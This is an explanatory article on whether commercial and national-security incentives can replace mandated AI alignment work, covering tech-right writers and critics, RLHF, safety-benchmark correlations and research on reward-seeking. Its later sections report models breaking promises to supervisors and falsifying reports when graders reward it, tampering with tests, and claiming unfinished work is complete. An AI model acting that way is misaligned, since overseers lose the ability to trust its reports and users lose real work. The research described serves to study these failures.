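# Market and national-security incentives for AI alignment research: the tech-right argument and its critics

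## What is the argument, and who makes it?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Many people in the field have thought of it as a precaution that careless developers skip to save money. But technology-minded writers on the American right, and alignment researchers who want their support, increasingly argue that aligned AI is better AI. They expect companies to pay for alignment to win customers and the United States to fund it to stay ahead of China, so they consider laws that compel safety work largely unnecessary.

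The tech right is a loose group of writers, investors and officials who combine support for fast technological progress with right-of-centre politics and distrust of regulation. It became prominent during the 2024 presidential campaign, when the investor Marc Andreessen, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others endorsed Donald Trump. Timothy B. Lee's December 2024 interview *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era* gives a good picture of the group as it gained power. Dean Ball, a policy writer who co-hosted the conversation, said technology founders had thought that if they went along with the Democratic Party's policies and helped fund them, the party would leave them alone. Jon Askonas, a politics professor at the Catholic University of America, said the break with the party also had a commercial cause. Venture investors had used up the easy opportunities in software and were moving into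 physical industries, where they ran into far more regulation.

The group has never agreed about AI. Musk supported SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the risks of advanced models, while Ball thought Andreessen seemed to oppose effectively any regulation of AI as a technology. Askonas guessed that JD Vance, then about to become vice president, would rank China as the top AI threat, followed by censorship, economic disruption, and perhaps a few other items before "AI safety." Anyone seeking money for alignment from this audience had good reason to talk about products and China.

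Reliability and interpretability are distinct from alignment. Reliability means doing the task correctly every time, across repeated tries and small changes in the request. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Reliability overlaps with alignment, but a system can have either without the other. A model may be trying to do what its user wants and still get it wrong, and a model that performs every checked task perfectly may behave differently when it does not detect a check. Customers mostly experience reliability, and much of the dispute is about whether paying for reliability also produces the rest of alignment.

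"Alignment" is also ambiguous about whose intentions count. In *2023*, an essay published in the spring of 2026 to set down views he had formed three years earlier, Ball defines alignment as a system's ability to "robustly adhere to a given set of values". He splits the subject into a technical problem (can anyone make a neural network do this?), a philosophical one (which values?) and a political one (who decides?). The argument from incentives mainly concerns the technical problem.

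### The argument in five steps

No single author sets the whole thing out in order. Assembled from several, it runs like this:

1. Alignment work improves the product, because a model that does what people mean is more useful to them.
2. Buyers reward the improvement, so developers invest in alignment to win business.
3. Governments need AI they can control before they can use it in defence, so they too will demand alignment.
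4. Rivalry with China strengthens both motives.
5. Mandates therefore add little to what companies and governments would do anyway.

A mandate here is a legal duty to do safety work, as opposed to a subsidy, a contract term or a voluntary standard.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay from early 2025, states the claim about products most clearly. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, wrote that models which reliably do what developers and users want "are simply better products". It was arguing against the idea of an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Its main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers first developed the method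 to make models less toxic and dangerous. The leading companies then adopted it because, according to AE Studio, a developer without it could no longer compete.

The example is good evidence that markets can bring a safety technique into general use, but weaker evidence that they bring in enough safety. It is the best case of commercial adoption, yet AE Studio, which champions the technique here, itself mentions "its serious shortcomings as an alignment technique".

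Ball reaches a similar view. He concluded that alignment is closer to a car's powertrain, the part that makes the car go, than to a pure safety feature like an airbag. If he is going to hand a model more and more of his work, including representing him to other people, he has to trust its judgment. So he thought it reasonable to bet that markets would reward better alignment. The analogy fits an assistant that negotiates on someone's behalf much better than one that answers trivia questions, which suggests that the commercial incentive should grow as people delegate more. But the analogy also assumes that users can tell good judgment from a convincing imitation.

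The defence premise has supporters well outside the tech right. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memorandum from the Federation of American Scientists, begins its case for interpretability research with a 2021 warning from the bipartisan National Security Commission on AI. The commission expected AI systems seen as unreliable to "stall out", because leaders would not adopt them, operators would mistrust them and Congress would not fund them. On this reasoning, interpretability would let a commander field a high-stakes system with some justified confidence.

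The rivalry with China can support two different conclusions. Advocates of deregulation tend to use it to argue that America should remove whatever slows its developers down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). The other conclusion is that America would not win the race by building a system it can't control. AE Studio's writers take this view, arguing that an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) would threaten American sovereignty "just as much as a Chinese-built one". Someone can accept that claim and still fear that the hurry to beat China will crowd out alignment work. The argument depends on the rivalry funding more of that work than it displaces.

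Even if we grant all of this, the conclusion about mandates does not follow. The first four premises concern which way incentives push. Whether mandates add anything depends on how strong those incentives are and whether they apply to the failures that would do the most harm.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who sound alike on this subject may be defending different claims. The modest claim is that some incentives for alignment exist because companies and armed forces gain something from it. Very few critics would deny this. The funding claim is that alignment is a national advantage that government should pay to develop. The sufficiency claim is that commercial and strategic incentives will produce enough alignment without any mandate.

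Two terms from economics help explain how these claims relate. A public good, such as published research, is something many people can use at once and that is hard to stop anyone from using. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. Private firms tend to underinvest in public goods because rivals can use the results for free, which is the standard reason for governments to fund basic research. The funding claim fits this reasoning well but is hard to reconcile with the sufficiency claim. If customers already paid for all the alignment research the country needed, nobody would have to ask Congress for more. A writer who asks has conceded that the market funds too little, and disagrees with supporters of mandates only over how to make up the shortfall.

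### AE Studio's pitch to Republicans

The fullest version of the funding claim is AE Studio's *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published in November 2024, shortly after Trump won the election. Its immediate audience was other alignment researchers. AE Studio had surveyed people in that field and in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and an important source of support for AI safety) and found that more than 98% did not identify as conservative. The company thought both groups were about to face a government they had no idea how to talk to.

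AE Studio suggested describing the effort to keep AI from disempowering humanity as conservative "in the most fundamental sense", because conservatives want to preserve civilisation's institutions. It held up Herman Kahn, the RAND Corporation strategist who insisted on analysing nuclear war when others would not, as a model of facing a terrible possibility squarely. For the response, it pointed to the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs as models of concentrated research with "lightweight governance", which would channel American ingenuity into the technical problem "rather than imposing restrictive regulations". On China, it invoked the "Pottinger Paradox", the idea that authoritarian leaders respond better to strength than to accommodation, and recommended that the United States lead aggressively on both capabilities and safety.

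AE Studio had already been trying this out in what it described as months of meetings with Republican policymakers, including representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staff and think-tank researchers. The briefers began with technical basics, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a model, then moved on to security holes at the major laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property. They didn't push particular measures until their listeners had grasped the scale of the technology. AE Studio said the listeners then began proposing measures themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute and Pentagon planning for AGI, and that lawmakers were also receptive to a public-private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

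This account comes from the people who gave the briefings, and they name none of the lawmakers. It is decent evidence that the framing gets a polite hearing, and perhaps more, but it is not evidence that votes or appropriations followed.

AE Studio disclosed its own stake in a footnote. It wrote that it had at first been reluctant to lobby for government support of "neglected approaches" to alignment because "it happens to be exactly what we are doing at AE Studio", but that people had advised it to be more direct and it was glad to have taken the advice. The proposal may still be a good one, but AE Studio would be an obvious candidate for the programme's grants.

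The post is also more conditional than its title suggests. AE Studio wrote that its ideas seem "significantly more plausible" if negative alignment taxes materialise, meaning alignment techniques that also make a system more capable, so that developers adopt them out of self-interest. It argued for seeking such techniques because the incoming government would not tolerate alignment that carried a significant cost. The claim that alignment pays is therefore partly a forecast about technology and partly a decision to look for the kinds of alignment that a competitive, deregulating Washington would accept. That is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it does not ensure that these kinds of alignment are the ones that prevent disasters.

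The company clearly supports the funding claim. In early 2025 it was still describing far too many alignment projects as "starved for resources and attention" and asking for grants, computing credits and preference in government contracts. It also suggested attaching an alignment condition to computing facilities on federal land.

### Hammond and Ball

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, is the closest thing the tech right has to a research department on AI. In FAI's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), Samuel Hammond, its director of AI policy and chief economist, praised the Trump administration's AI strategy for handling risk through investment in information sharing, oversight and research rather than "sweeping, reactive regulation". He also welcomed its support for interpretability and for research on AI control, the study of how to keep a system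 in check even if it is misaligned.

Hammond goes beyond the funding claim. He wrote that the leading laboratories' ability to omit or delay sharing relevant information with the government "shouldn't even be an option", which reads as a call for a duty to share it. He had gone further in 2024, in ninety-five short theses on AI that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz went through one by one in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*. Hammond thought most proposed AI regulations were ill-conceived or premature, but he called temporary safety testing and disclosure for the largest developers "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", and denied that requiring them for training runs above $100 million would be a meaningful barrier to entry. In another thesis he calls the creation of a superintelligence "inherently dangerous and destabilizing, independent of the hardness of alignment". On this view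 even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be a hazard, so someone who holds it cannot rest the case on well-aligned products.

Hammond argues from national security and state capacity. He does not claim in the 2025 post that customers will pay for alignment. His colleagues have pressed for public money. In *Updates from the AI Team*, a summary of the foundation's work in 2026, Drayson reports that a congressional discussion draft included a request for $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models, in line with an FAI researcher's recommendations.

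Ball comes nearer to the sufficiency claim than anyone else in this group. According to his own *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, and he went to FAI after leaving the White House. In *2023* he judged the technical problem of alignment to be tractable and "on track to be addressed for the coming years", partly because markets would reward progress and partly because people inside every laboratory already worried about it. The second reason depends on the motives of particular staff, which a company may not preserve as it grows.

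Ball makes this bet only "for the foreseeable future", and nobody knows how well present methods will work on much more capable systems. He gives the example of a future Claude, Anthropic's model, so deeply embedded in infrastructure and large organisations that Americans can hardly imagine switching it off. Anthropic then trains its successor on data full of evidence that humans depend on the existing model and are less intelligent than it. Ball says we do not know how much harder alignment would be in that case. According to a commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a critical reply to the essay, Ball has since said that "alignment may become a more central issue for me again", depending on how well it works for widely deployed systems smarter than people.

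Ball's resistance to regulation also rests mainly on arguments other than incentives. In *2023* he argues that aligning a language model means making ethical and political choices, that this is an expressive act protected by the First Amendment, and that government must not decide what alignment is. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast on global problems, he objected that nobody yet understands the technology well enough to govern it, and that early rules are hard to undo. These arguments would hold even if markets did nothing for alignment. In the same interview he explained why he supported SB 53, California's milder successor to SB 1047, which he would have had no reason to support if he thought market incentives were fully sufficient.

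After writing the essay, Ball announced in *That Untravell'd World* (18 June 2026) that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as Head of Strategic Futures, leading a small team on catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, and relations between laboratories and governments. He remained a non-resident senior fellow at FAI and said that, with some exceptions, OpenAI would have no approval over his newsletter. He had been thinking about joining a laboratory for a few months before the company approached him. By his own account, the powertrain argument dates from 2023, so the job can't have led him to it, but he now writes about whether AI companies need regulating as an employee of one.

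### Andreessen and Sacks

The investors and officials who oppose regulation most loudly say little about alignment incentives. Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, and by June 2026 he was also on the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI and said big AI companies should be free to build "as fast and aggressively as they can". The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* adds that his plan had governments and the private sector working together to manage risks.

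Andreessen reaches the same conclusion about mandates and shares half of the premise about China, but for different reasons. a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast version, says he prefers open markets to regulation and believes that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. If there is little danger, it hardly matters whether the market pays anyone to avert it. AE Studio hoped that Andreessen and people like him might fund alignment research, but it was not reporting his views.

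David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, made his best-known statement on the subject in August 2025. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it. Sacks argued that "Doomer narratives" had assumed a rapid take-off, in which one model improves itself and leaves all others behind. He said the leading models were instead clustering at similar levels, overtaking one another and specialising. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying of five American companies competing at the frontier, "This brings out the best in everyone". He allowed that the situation could change. His argument is about the concentration of power, and competition could well prevent a monopoly without making any competitor's model better aligned.

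So hardly anyone holds the sufficiency claim in full. Andreessen accepts its conclusion but not its premises. Ball accepts its premises in part, but only for a limited time and alongside a California statute. Readers are more likely to get the claim from several authors taken together than from any one author who defends it. The funding claim does have advocates, and they have asked for substantial sums.

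### The critics' case

Critics accept that some alignment work sells, but deny that this shows market incentives are enough to make AI safe. Developers in a race may each give up safety for speed because they fear that rivals will, even if all of them would prefer to go slower. Much of the harm from a serious failure would be an externality, falling on people who never bought the product. The most serious failures are also the hardest for buyers to detect, because a model that behaves well only under inspection looks the same during inspection as one that always behaves well. *Who aligns the alignment researchers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that incentives pull research organisations towards making AI more capable and away from aligning it. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, raises the concern that companies which must sell products for "likely-mundane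 tasks" will develop alignment methods that suit those tasks but may be poorly suited to averting catastrophe. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves and would prefer thoughtful regulation.

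## Does alignment work make AI models more capable?

The argument from incentives rests on the technical claim that training a model to do what people intend also makes it perform better. If so, developers have a selfish reason to do alignment work. Otherwise, they have to give up some performance for safety, which some of them will refuse to do. The evidence supports the claim for some safety properties and contradicts it for others, including several that alignment researchers worry about most.

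The alignment tax can take the form of extra spending, more computing time, a later release or worse performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a September 2024 post by AE Studio, uses a scale from the alignment field's own wiki. The scale runs from "no tax", where alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to "max tax", where aligning the system destroys all its performance, which makes alignment impossible in practice.

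AE Studio proposed extending the scale below zero, to a negative alignment tax. In the best case it could imagine, a technique would remove the risk of extinction and improve capability so clearly that anyone trying to build AGI would have to adopt it, so even developers who cared nothing about safety would build safe systems. The company called the idea "fairly speculative and optimistic" and said no robust techniques of this kind existed yet. It offered a few early examples as a proof of concept, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

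### How RLHF turns a text predictor into an assistant

A developer begins by training a neural network to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The result, a base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. If someone types "How do I fix a dripping tap?", it may continue with three more questions about plumbing, because that is what often comes next on a web forum. *What is Reinforcement Learning?*, an online guide, outlines the two main stages of the remedy: training a reward model on people's preferences, then optimising the language model against it. Developers usually add a round of imitation first, so the whole process runs like this:

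1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and people pick the one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of two points means about 88%.
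4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of step 1. Without it, training can produce strange text that happens to score well.

The commercial appeal comes mostly from step 2. People prefer answers that address the request and dislike abusive or dangerous ones, so a single set of comparisons pushes the model towards being both useful and harmless. *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites GPT-4, which is both far more useful and far better aligned than its base version. A company that sold the base version would have had very few customers, regardless of its views on safety.

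Step 4 can go wrong because training maximises a score that is only a proxy for what people want. A model that gets better at scoring well will usually get better at pleasing people too, but not always.

### The early evidence

The best-known measurement of the alignment tax comes from Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes at length. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) lost some capability when Anthropic trained them this way, while larger models became more capable. The larger models could also learn specialised skills such as coding or summarising without becoming less aligned or less able. Anthropic concluded that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability", one that larger models have the capacity to learn alongside other skills.

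The Anthropic result was good news, and it held up well enough that every leading developer adopted RLHF. But it covers one technique on the models of 2022, and alignment there meant giving answers that people rated as helpful and harmless. One reader of the post observed that usefulness and alignment are, in this setting, two measures of nearly the same thing, since a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. RLHF produces a large gain where the two overlap, but the result provides little evidence about behaviour that raters never saw.

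The post also pointed to OpenAI's newly released o1 models, which work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning before they answer. AE Studio believed that OpenAI had trained them by rewarding each step of the reasoning instead of only the final result, and that this had improved both capability and alignment. It cited a fourfold improvement on a demanding version of StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules). A commenter replied that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirmed nor denied the use of this training method. The improvement was real, but AE Studio's explanation for it was a guess. Jailbreak resistance also protects against malicious users, which is different from making sure a model's own aims are sound.

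In its 2025 essay, AE Studio added ten more studies and a comparison with the F-16. Reformers called the Lightweight Fighter Mafia had campaigned for the fighter because they wanted a light aircraft designed to manage speed, altitude and agility efficiently. Military leaders thought this naive and preferred heavy, heavily armed planes. The F-16 then beat heavier fighters in the air, and armed forces around the world bought it whether or not they shared the reformers' theories. AE Studio expects aligned AI to win over sceptics in the same way.

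The comparison with fighter aircraft works for any safety property that also improves performance. Agility won dogfights, and an air force could measure it in trial flights before buying. But behaving well when nobody is checking does not make a model perform better in a product demonstration.

AE Studio had published nearly the same text three days earlier as *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, with solar power in place of the F-16. Solar panels fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, which the company credits to deliberate research, policy support and growing scale. The analogy supports public funding better than it supports leaving alignment to the market, because governments paid for much of the early decline. In a footnote that the F-16 version lacks, AE Studio writes that methods like its ten examples are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems,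 and that greater capability can create new alignment problems by giving models more ways around human oversight.

The ten studies are mixed evidence that alignment work makes models more capable. Four report better results in mathematics, commonsense reasoning or planning. In one of these, the model generates many candidate answers, recombines them and refines the best. This helps it solve harder problems, but seems to have little to do with aligning a model with anyone's intentions. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2023) shows that averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF keeps most of the ability that alignment training would otherwise erase. This is evidence that alignment training reduced the model's abilities and that developers can limit the loss.

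### Objections from alignment researchers

The comments under *The case for a negative alignment tax* contain some of the best criticism of the idea. One commenter distinguished the average effect of alignment research on capability from how much harder it is to build safe advanced AI than unsafe advanced AI. Alignment research can improve capability on average without narrowing that gap. Suppose a developer could build a dangerous superhuman system in five years and a safe one in eight, and a new alignment technique shortens both timelines by a year. The technique has a negative tax by any ordinary accounting, but the dangerous system still arrives three years before the safe one.

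AE Studio accepted the distinction and replied that it was looking for techniques strong enough to make the safe route the quickest, so that anyone who wanted maximum capability would have to take it. Such techniques would answer the objection, but neither RLHF nor anything else on the company's list comes close to doing this.

Another commenter argued that training a model to refuse requests always sacrifices some capability. They said a model would probably become more capable if its raters judged answers only on helpfulness and ignored harm, and that users often complain about what models won't do. AE Studio thought this was a stretch, because the improvement from GPT-4's base version to GPT-4 far outweighs a few refusals. The two were using different baselines. RLHF as a whole brings large gains over a raw text predictor, but developers today are deciding how much harmlessness training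 to add to a model they have already trained to be helpful. The commenter is probably right that this addition reduces capability.

Alignment work also has an opportunity cost. If a company knows a cheaper way to raise capability, money it spends on alignment buys less capability than it could have elsewhere, even when the alignment work helps a little. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. RLHF plausibly was in 2022, but being the cheapest way is a demanding standard for the next technique to meet.

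The harshest critic in the thread held that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad. On this view, failures that people can't recognise remain, and the model looks safer than it is. AE Studio agreed that RLHF would not scale to much stronger systems. But it pointed out that this kind of training is largely why current models don't explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asks, and said it would be odd to call that a setback. The critic's deeper worry is that if a test rewards good appearances, a rising score may show only that models have become more skilful.

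### Which safety tests are capability tests

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they treated it as a measure of each model's general capability. For each safety test, they then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the models' ranking by capability matches their ranking by safety score. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always looks safer, and a negative correlation means that it tends to look less safe.

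About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. MT-Bench, which rates a model's answers in conversation and which researchers often use to measure alignment, had a 79% correlation with capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms. All three figures are higher than the average correlation between ordinary capability tests, which was 67.5%.

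Three measures of social bias, by contrast, correlated only weakly with capability, between −37% and 33%. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak had correlations of −28% to −43%. Sycophancy, the habit of repeating back whatever answer the user seems to favour, got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −67%. Safety scores also fell on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, with correlations of −81% to −88%. The weapons figures are negative almost by construction, because a model scores as safer on those tests by knowing less. Still, a more knowledgeable model is more dangerous in the wrong hands unless someone does extra work to prevent it.

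The result can depend on which measure is used. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error, a purer measure, had a correlation of only 20%. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the Brier score's formula, which adds the squared calibration error to a term that shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on honesty about uncertainty when its model had simply learned more facts. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*, whether or not the company means to mislead.

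These correlations complicate the negative-tax claim. AE Studio says that alignment work produces capability, whereas the correlations suggest that ordinary capability work produces much of what people measure as alignment. That is reassuring for models' handling of common misconceptions and everyday moral knowledge, which developers will improve anyway. But it also means that some of the evidence for a negative tax counts one improvement twice, once as capability and once as alignment. The funding claim has a practical problem too. A commenter on *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* asked whether government could tell real alignment work from capability work that a company had relabelled to collect a subsidy, and officials will struggle to do so if half the standard tests don't distinguish the two.

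The study covers only models from 2024 or earlier, and it notes that a weak correlation with capability doesn't make a test a good one. A correlation across models also doesn't show that capability caused the safer behaviour, since the companies that built the strongest models may have done the most safety training. Experiments that follow one model through training give more direct evidence.

### What reinforcement learning selects for

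Developers have moved on from the training methods that produced most of this evidence. They now put a lot of computing power into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic grader checks whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. This training is aimed almost entirely at capability, so it is a good test of whether making models more capable also makes them more aligned.

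*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and an aligned model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In an example from *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a coding model sees that it could cheat by hard-coding the answers to its tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and writes honest code. The customer gets what they ordered, but the model's reason for writing honest code depends on there being a grader.

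The researchers, from the safety laboratory Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this problem by changing what the model believed. They started with four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, before any safety training. They then trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while its twin's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If the choice of quotation marks changed with the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader. The researchers gave the leadership the opposite preference to rule out an innocent explanation, because a model that had read only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

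Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Much less changed over the run when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to everyone. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

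A second experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish the job. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same pattern appeared in a scenario about falsifying reports to a regulator. By the end of the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that honesty would score well.

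Højmark and colleagues caution that they studied one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and that the snapshots lacked the safety training OpenAI gives its products. Their result therefore describes the effects of capability training alone. They also found supporting evidence elsewhere. When another research group trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a way that taught it to tamper with its tests, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. With a second model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

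*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. The original team needed many attempts to get the invented documents to work reliably, and warned that failure on a new model might mean only that the set-up was poor. But the result could equally mean that Olmo's training did not reward this habit, in which case developers may be able to avoid it by choosing their training tasks well.

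### When an unwanted trait spreads

Researchers have begun to work out the general rule. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how the trait varies with success. Put roughly for a model in training:

change in the trait's average level ∝ covariance between the trait and the reward

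Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it, if the trait tends to appear in answers that score well. In a toy experiment, researchers rewarded a simple program only for the quality of its actions, and gave some actions an extra trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when better actions tended to have it, and rarer when worse actions did. Training could not create the trait if none of the available actions had it.

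This suggests a more precise version of the claim that alignment is useful. Capability training will strengthen an aligned trait to the extent that answers showing that trait score higher. Careful instruction-following usually scores higher, and so does honesty when the grader detects lies. If the grader misses them, an agent that quietly breaks a rule and passes the tests scores higher than one that stops and admits it is stuck.

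Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a fuller account of these pressures. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader wants helps on nearly every test, including those where a trick learned on another test is useless. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning take over even if it is very rare at the start.

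If the prediction holds, it counts against the incentives argument. Companies vary their training because customers want one agent that can handle many kinds of work. The commercial pressure that makes the agent more useful would also make its good behaviour depend more on whether a grader is present.

### Can developers add alignment separately?

Alignment training might make up for this, and recent results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak et al., March 2026) compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. Between initial training and reinforcement learning, one copy trained on 230,000 invented documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another trained on documents about systems that behave badly. The third skipped this stage. None had safety training afterwards.

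The extra stage did not measurably reduce capability. All three models did about equally well on a graduate-level science test and on competitive programming. But the stage also helped little where help would matter most. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In conversation, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did about as well as the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, and both matched or beat the one trained on neither. On agentic tests, in which the model takes actions such as running code, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The researchers remain hopeful about other versions of the method.

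Another result from the same study is more encouraging for the tech right. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning alone, alignment scores rose on every conversational test except a blackmail scenario. A more capable model may better understand what people want from it, or it may better recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI has noted elsewhere that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment tests. No one, including a buyer, can tell from rising scores alone which explanation is right.

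Deliberate training for good conduct has done better than training on stories about it. OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in health, education, law and other fields, rewarding honesty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare. The model did better than one given the same amount of computing power on more than 80% of over 50 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, most of them unlike the training conversations. This shows that effort can improve alignment. It is weaker evidence for a negative alignment tax, because better conduct on these tests may not win a company any customers.

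Capability work and alignment work overlap only in some areas. Each percentage in the table is the correlation with general capability that Ren and colleagues measured across chat models.

| Effect of capability work | Safety property | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies it | Giving answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% on two tests |
| Supplies it | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| Supplies it | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
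| Seems to supply it | Good conduct in test conversations | Scores rose during reinforcement learning on all but one test (OpenAI), though awareness of being tested may explain part of the rise |
| Leaves it largely alone | Avoiding social bias | −37% to 33% on three tests |
| Leaves it largely alone | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20%, using RMS calibration error |
| Leaves it largely alone, or slightly worsens it | Resisting jailbreaks | −28% to −43% on three kinds of attack |
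| May worsen it | Telling users things they don't want to hear | −67% on a test of sycophancy |
| May worsen it | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −81% to −88%, nearly by construction |
| May worsen it | Staying honest when the grader seems to reward something else | The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over one o3 run (Højmark and colleagues), but vigji found no similar effect in Olmo 3 |

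## Will customers pay for safer models?

Developers must pay for any safety that does not result from making models more capable, and most companies will do so only if customers reward them for it. Customers will provide that incentive only if they notice failures, care enough to pay to avoid them, can tell which supplier's model fails less, and then pay more or switch suppliers.

### Failures that buyers notice

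A developer whose coding agents often deleted customers' data against instructions would lose business even if no regulator intervened. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database after an employee told it to leave the database alone. The company finds out within hours, pays for the recovery itself, and can ask other customers whether rival agents do the same. Its engineers may be able to switch to another model in a few days.

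*Your AIs don't do what you want* collects more than three thousand real cases of reward hacking, in which a model does something its developer didn't intend because training rewarded it. The damage ranges from minor inconvenience to losses of thousands of dollars. According to the post, developers pushed models so strongly to finish tasks that the models learned to break safeguards rather than leave a task undone. The losses are small mainly because people still give agents small jobs, and should grow as the jobs get bigger. But the collection doesn't give failure rates, so buyers can't use it to choose a supplier.

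Some failures take longer to notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes long and difficult projects carried out mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The models often stopped early and reported that they had finished, sometimes with a long list of accomplishments. On very hard tasks, they often cheated without clearly disclosing it. AI reviewers tended to miss the cheating unless told what kind to look for. The author's impression is that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work is hard to check.

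This is one person's experience, and the author says closely supervised programming causes far fewer problems. But if the impression is right, customers are more satisfied with the hardest work than its quality warrants. A developer could then raise its sales by improving either the work or how good it looks.

### Failures that buyers miss

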